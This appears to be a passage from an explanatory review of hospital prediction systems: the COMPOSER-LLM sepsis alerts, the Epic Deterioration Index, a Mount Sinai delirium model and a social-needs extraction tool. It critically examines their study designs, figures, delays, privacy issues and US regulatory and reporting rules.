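The team then ran the system in a prospective single-arm trial, in which it made predictions for new patients without a comparison group. Such a trial can show that the software receives notes in time and still ranks new patients well, but it cannot show that patients benefit, because nobody knows how they would have fared without the system.

The newer note-reading systems in the table also use tabular records. COMPOSER-LLM uses a ready-made language model rather than one trained on its hospital's notes, which makes the system much easier to copy elsewhere.

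### Sepsis alerts that use notes in uncertain cases

COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts sepsis from tabular data in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) added a language model to it in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*.

1. Every hour, starting two hours after triage, COMPOSER scores the patient's risk of sepsis in the next four hours from laboratory values, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and drugs.
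2. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert immediately. A score below 0.5 triggers nothing.
3. For scores in between, software splits the patient's notes into overlapping passages of 1,000 tokens. For each of about 50 signs, such as fever or jaundice, it retrieves the five most relevant passages and asks Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, whether the sign is present. It asks three times and keeps the majority answer.
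4. A formula ranks severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is in the top five and the language model has also found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

For a condition D, the formula is

P(D | signs) ∝ P(D) × P(sign₁ | D) × P(sign₂ | D) × …

The multiplication assumes that signs are independent among patients with the same condition. Related signs, such as fever and raised inflammatory markers, may therefore count twice.

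In May and June 2024, the system ran silently on live data from 754 patients, 139 of whom had sepsis.

| Version | Sensitivity | PPV | False alarms per 100 patient-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 3.4 |
| With a likelihood of sepsis calculated from the notes | 70.5% | 36.3% | 2.0 |
| With the ranking of 19 conditions | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.86 |

Results on stored records from 2023 were similar to the live results, so incomplete live notes did not noticeably harm performance. When the team asked the language model directly whether patients in the stored records had sepsis, sensitivity fell from 72.1% to 34.4% and positive predictive value (PPV) from 52.9% to 35.1%. This supports using the language model to extract evidence and a formula to weigh it.

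The comparison also shows that the full system relied on notes for more than half of the cases it found. Scores above 0.75 triggered an alert in both versions, so they can account for at most 34.4 of the full system's 72.1 points of sensitivity. The rest must have come from scores in the middle range, where an alert requires a note.

The PPV of 58.2% is probably too high because the scoring rules were uneven. An alert for a septic patient counted as correct if severe sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five, but an alert for any other patient counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. In live use, nurses would also receive the false alerts in which it ranked second to fifth. Sensitivity is probably too high as well, because the study included only patients whose COMPOSER score exceeded 0.5 at some point, so septic patients whose scores never did are not counted as missed.

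Two physicians on the research team reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that they "had bacterial infections". The system's design also partly explains the result, since it issues alerts in the middle range only if the language model finds a suspected bacterial infection.

No nurse saw the alerts, so the study provides no evidence that COMPOSER-LLM helps patients. There is some evidence that the original version does. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) described that version in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*. It uses only tabular records and is designed to return "indeterminate" for unfamiliar cases. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths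 from sepsis after it was introduced in the two UCSD departments, but this fall cannot be credited to notes because the original version does not use them.

### A deterioration score that calls a response team

The Epic Deterioration Index also uses only structured data. Epic, which sells record systems, built it to estimate a patient's risk of serious decline using vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, set it to alert a rapid response team (critical care staff who come to patients on ordinary wards) when a patient reaches the highest-risk category, which the trade site HIT Consultant gives as a score above 60. The site also describes rules that block alerts for patients already receiving intensive or comfort care, or who have had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

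A 2026 study in *NEJM AI* compared outcomes for 23,132 high-risk patients before and after 11 hospitals introduced these alerts. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, rapid response calls rose from 25.3% of hospital stays to 37.5%, and deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

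The raw death rates imply a 24% fall in the odds of death. After the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, the fall was 18%, so some of the raw improvement probably came from a change in the patients. The adjusted fall can't be attributed to the score alone, because the hospitals also trained staff, put alerts in the record system and notified response teams automatically. The researchers attribute the benefit to the combination. Treatments and staffing may also have changed between the two periods. Becker's Hospital Review had earlier reported a 15% relative fall in inpatient deaths six months into the rollout, but that figure comes from the same kind of comparison in the same hospital group, so it is not independent confirmation.

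Stanford Hospital provides a stronger test of the index. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients on either side of an alert threshold. At Stanford, a score of 65 sent an alert to the patient's nurse and physician, who then met and worked through a checklist. Patients who score 64 and 66 are about equally ill, but only the second group triggers an alert. The estimated effect is

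effect = (rate of bad outcomes just above 65) − (rate just below 65).

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* compares patients with scores on either side of the alert threshold of 65. Among 9,938 patients, the alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the share who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Gradual changes in staffing or treatment affect both sides of the threshold equally, so they do not distort this estimate as they would a before-and-after comparison. The design cannot show whether alerts help patients with scores far above 65.

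Of the two hospital groups, Stanford counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome that earlier action might prevent, while RWJBarnabas used the call as the early action. A rise in calls would be a failure at Stanford but a sign of success at RWJBarnabas, so deaths are a better basis for comparing the two studies.

### A delirium model at two hospitals

Delirium, or sudden confusion, is common among older hospital patients and easy to miss. A team at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York looks for it with the Confusion Assessment Method (CAM), a standard bedside assessment. Friedman, Parchure and colleagues built a model to help the team decide whom to assess first (*Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification*, 2025).

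The model uses a simple classifier, not a large language model. The classifier counts selected words in the nursing and progress notes from the previous 12 hours and produces one score. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then combines this score with laboratory results, vital signs, clinical assessments and heart tracings. Every day, the software calculates a risk for each patient aged 60 or over outside intensive care, and the record system highlights high-risk patients in color.

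During 13 months of live use, the delirium model had an AUROC of 0.94 across 19,615 admissions, compared with 0.82 in a test on older records. A follow-up study in JAMA Network Open tested it without retraining at a second hospital, Mount Sinai Morningside. Yesil (2026), in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*, reports that it had an AUROC of 0.91 and a positive predictive value of 25.9% there.

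The live AUROC at the first hospital is probably too high. The sensitivity of 83%, specificity of 90% and PPV of 19% imply about 540 cases of delirium among the 19,615 admissions. The team found 519 cases in the 3,031 admissions it assessed in the same months, so the study seems to have counted nearly everyone without an assessment as free of delirium. The team assessed high-scoring patients first, so a patient with delirium and a low score could easily go unassessed and count as a correct prediction. In the test on older records, every patient had an assessment, which may be why the AUROC was lower. The AUROC of 0.91 at Morningside may be too high for the same reason.

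The "detection rate" in these studies is the share of assessments in which staff find delirium, not the share of delirium cases that they find. It rose from 4.4% to 17.2% at the first hospital and from 9.2% to 19.6% at Morningside, but it would rise whenever staff assessed riskier patients, even if they found no additional cases. Raw counts are more informative. Staff at the first hospital found far more cases after the model was introduced while assessing fewer admissions, with 519 cases in 3,031 assessed admissions compared with 184 in 3,992 before.

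The model may not have caused all of that increase. The two periods were four years apart. Before the model, each patient received only one assessment, but afterwards high-risk patients could have several. The patients the team assessed in the second period also had more comorbidities.

Friedman and colleagues also report a lower median daily dose of benzodiazepines, sedatives that can cause delirium. But the median includes only patients who took the drugs, and the share of patients who did rose from 21% to 45%. If the additional patients took small doses, the median would fall without any patient's dose being reduced.

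Yesil warns that false alarms could burden staff, since about three in four flagged patients at Morningside did not have delirium. The burden depends on what staff do after a flag. At the first hospital, a flag changes the order in which a dedicated team sees patients, so a false alarm leads to one bedside assessment. A hospital without such a team would have to find somebody to do the assessments. Yesil adds that the second study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications.

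The results are also weak evidence that the text part of the model works elsewhere. Both hospitals belong to the same health system, and the note score was less influential than a structured assessment of whether patients knew who and where they were and what time it was, which ranked first among the inputs. To test the text separately, researchers would have to compare the model at Morningside with and without its note score. In *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the rigor and clinical readiness of such models across the field as uncertain.

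### Social needs in San Francisco

*Deploying an AI-Based Social Needs Extraction Engine* (Raths, 2026) describes a generative AI system in use at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital that extracts information but does not make predictions. The software reviews notes and tables for 22 kinds of social and behavioral need, suggests services that might help, and can fill in about 20 referral forms. Social workers review the assessments and suggestions before any recommendation reaches a patient.

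Such a system might use Mrs. Marsh's note to list her bereavement and her difficulty coping alone. A social worker could then ask her whether this is right. A forecast that a patient has a 28% risk of returning to hospital cannot be checked this way, because neither outcome would show that the estimate was wrong.

A social worker who reads only the system's output can catch needs it reported wrongly but not needs it missed, such as a housing need shown by an eviction notice mentioned in an old letter.

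Correctly identifying a patient's need helps only if a service is available and the patient uses it. The hospital's team is developing AI-supported follow-up to check whether referred patients get help. Comparing their results with those of similar patients who had only the usual social work review would show whether the software improves care.

### How a successful alert changes its own score

An alert that prompts successful treatment can make the prediction behind it look wrong, as ordinary treatment does in stored records. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra help, and a model flags 150 patients, including 60 of those 100.

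| | Nobody acts on the flags | Staff prevent half of the flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 | 30 |
| All patients who deteriorate | 100 | 70 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |

The alerts have spared 30 patients, but a hospital that monitors only accuracy would conclude that the model had become much worse. Retraining on these records would make the model underestimate the risk of similar patients who get no extra help.

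A flag that leads to screening can distort results in the opposite direction. At Mount Sinai, for example, the model's scores influenced which patients received the assessment that could confirm delirium.

A silent run avoids both distortions, but it measures only accuracy. To measure an alert's effect on patients, a hospital needs a comparison group that differs only in whether staff receive the alert. It could withhold a random share of alerts, which is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether the alerts help. A hospital group could also introduce the system at its hospitals in random order. That design would have suited the extension of the deterioration alerts to ten more New Jersey hospitals.

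### Delay, cost, privacy and tracing

Waiting for notes causes the longest delay in emergency care. COMPOSER-LLM cannot assess a patient with a middling score until someone has started an emergency note, an admission note, a progress note or an imaging report. Half of the septic patients in the live run developed sepsis within 2.3 hours of triage, and the system made its first prediction at two hours, so a doctor who writes the note at the end of a consultation may be too late. To reduce this delay, the software read unfinished notes during the live run. The timing figures are not entirely consistent. The team reports excluding patients who had sepsis before the first prediction, but a quarter of the septic patients developed it within 1.2 hours of triage.

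The deterioration index needs new numbers every 15 minutes, and few clinicians write notes that often. Delay matters less for a daily delirium score, which can use a note written several hours earlier. Structured data can also be late, for example when a nurse measures blood pressure at 14:00 and enters it an hour later.

The computing power a system needs depends more on how it reads the notes than on whether it reads them. Mount Sinai's word-count classifier needs very little. Mixtral 8x7B has about 45 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and needs several graphics processors. If COMPOSER-LLM checks every sign three times, one patient's review takes about 150 prompts. The hospital ran it only for uncertain cases, which kept reviews to about ten a day, and switched the hardware off between reviews.

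Free text also creates more privacy problems than fixed fields. Software can delete a name or address column from a table, but in Mrs. Marsh's note, her husband's death and her daughter's worry appear in the middle of clinical sentences. UCSD ran its open model inside its own secure cloud, so no notes went to an outside company. Training a model on notes, as NYU did, adds a risk because language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. Referral forms may also send sensitive details to organizations outside the hospital.

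Tabular inputs do not guarantee that staff can trace an output to its source. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention* describes the deterioration index as a logistic regression with 31 measures, a type of model that is normally easy to inspect. But *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (2021) notes that Epic had not made the model's structure, parameters or training procedures public. COMPOSER-LLM gives a short justification for each sign it finds in the notes, which a doctor can compare with the retrieved passages. The tabular score that it uses first is harder to explain because it comes from a neural network. At Mount Sinai, staff can hover over a risk to see which features contributed, but the note score combines many words into one number.

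### US law and reporting guidelines

The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some clinical decision software from the rules for medical devices. To qualify, software must support a health professional's decision and let that person independently review the basis for each recommendation. An extracted value with its quoted passage fits this condition well, but a bare risk score does not, especially if staff have only minutes to respond. The exemption covers medical information about a patient in general, so it applies to notes as well as tables. It excludes software that analyzes medical images or signals from measuring devices, so models that take data directly from a bedside monitor might not qualify.

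TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for prediction models, recommends that researchers define every input and state how and when it was measured. They should also describe the people who assessed any inputs requiring subjective judgement, and explain how users should handle missing or poor-quality inputs. For a smoking field extracted from notes, a useful report would give the types of note and their filing cut-off, the language model's version and prompt, and what the prediction model receives when no note exists.
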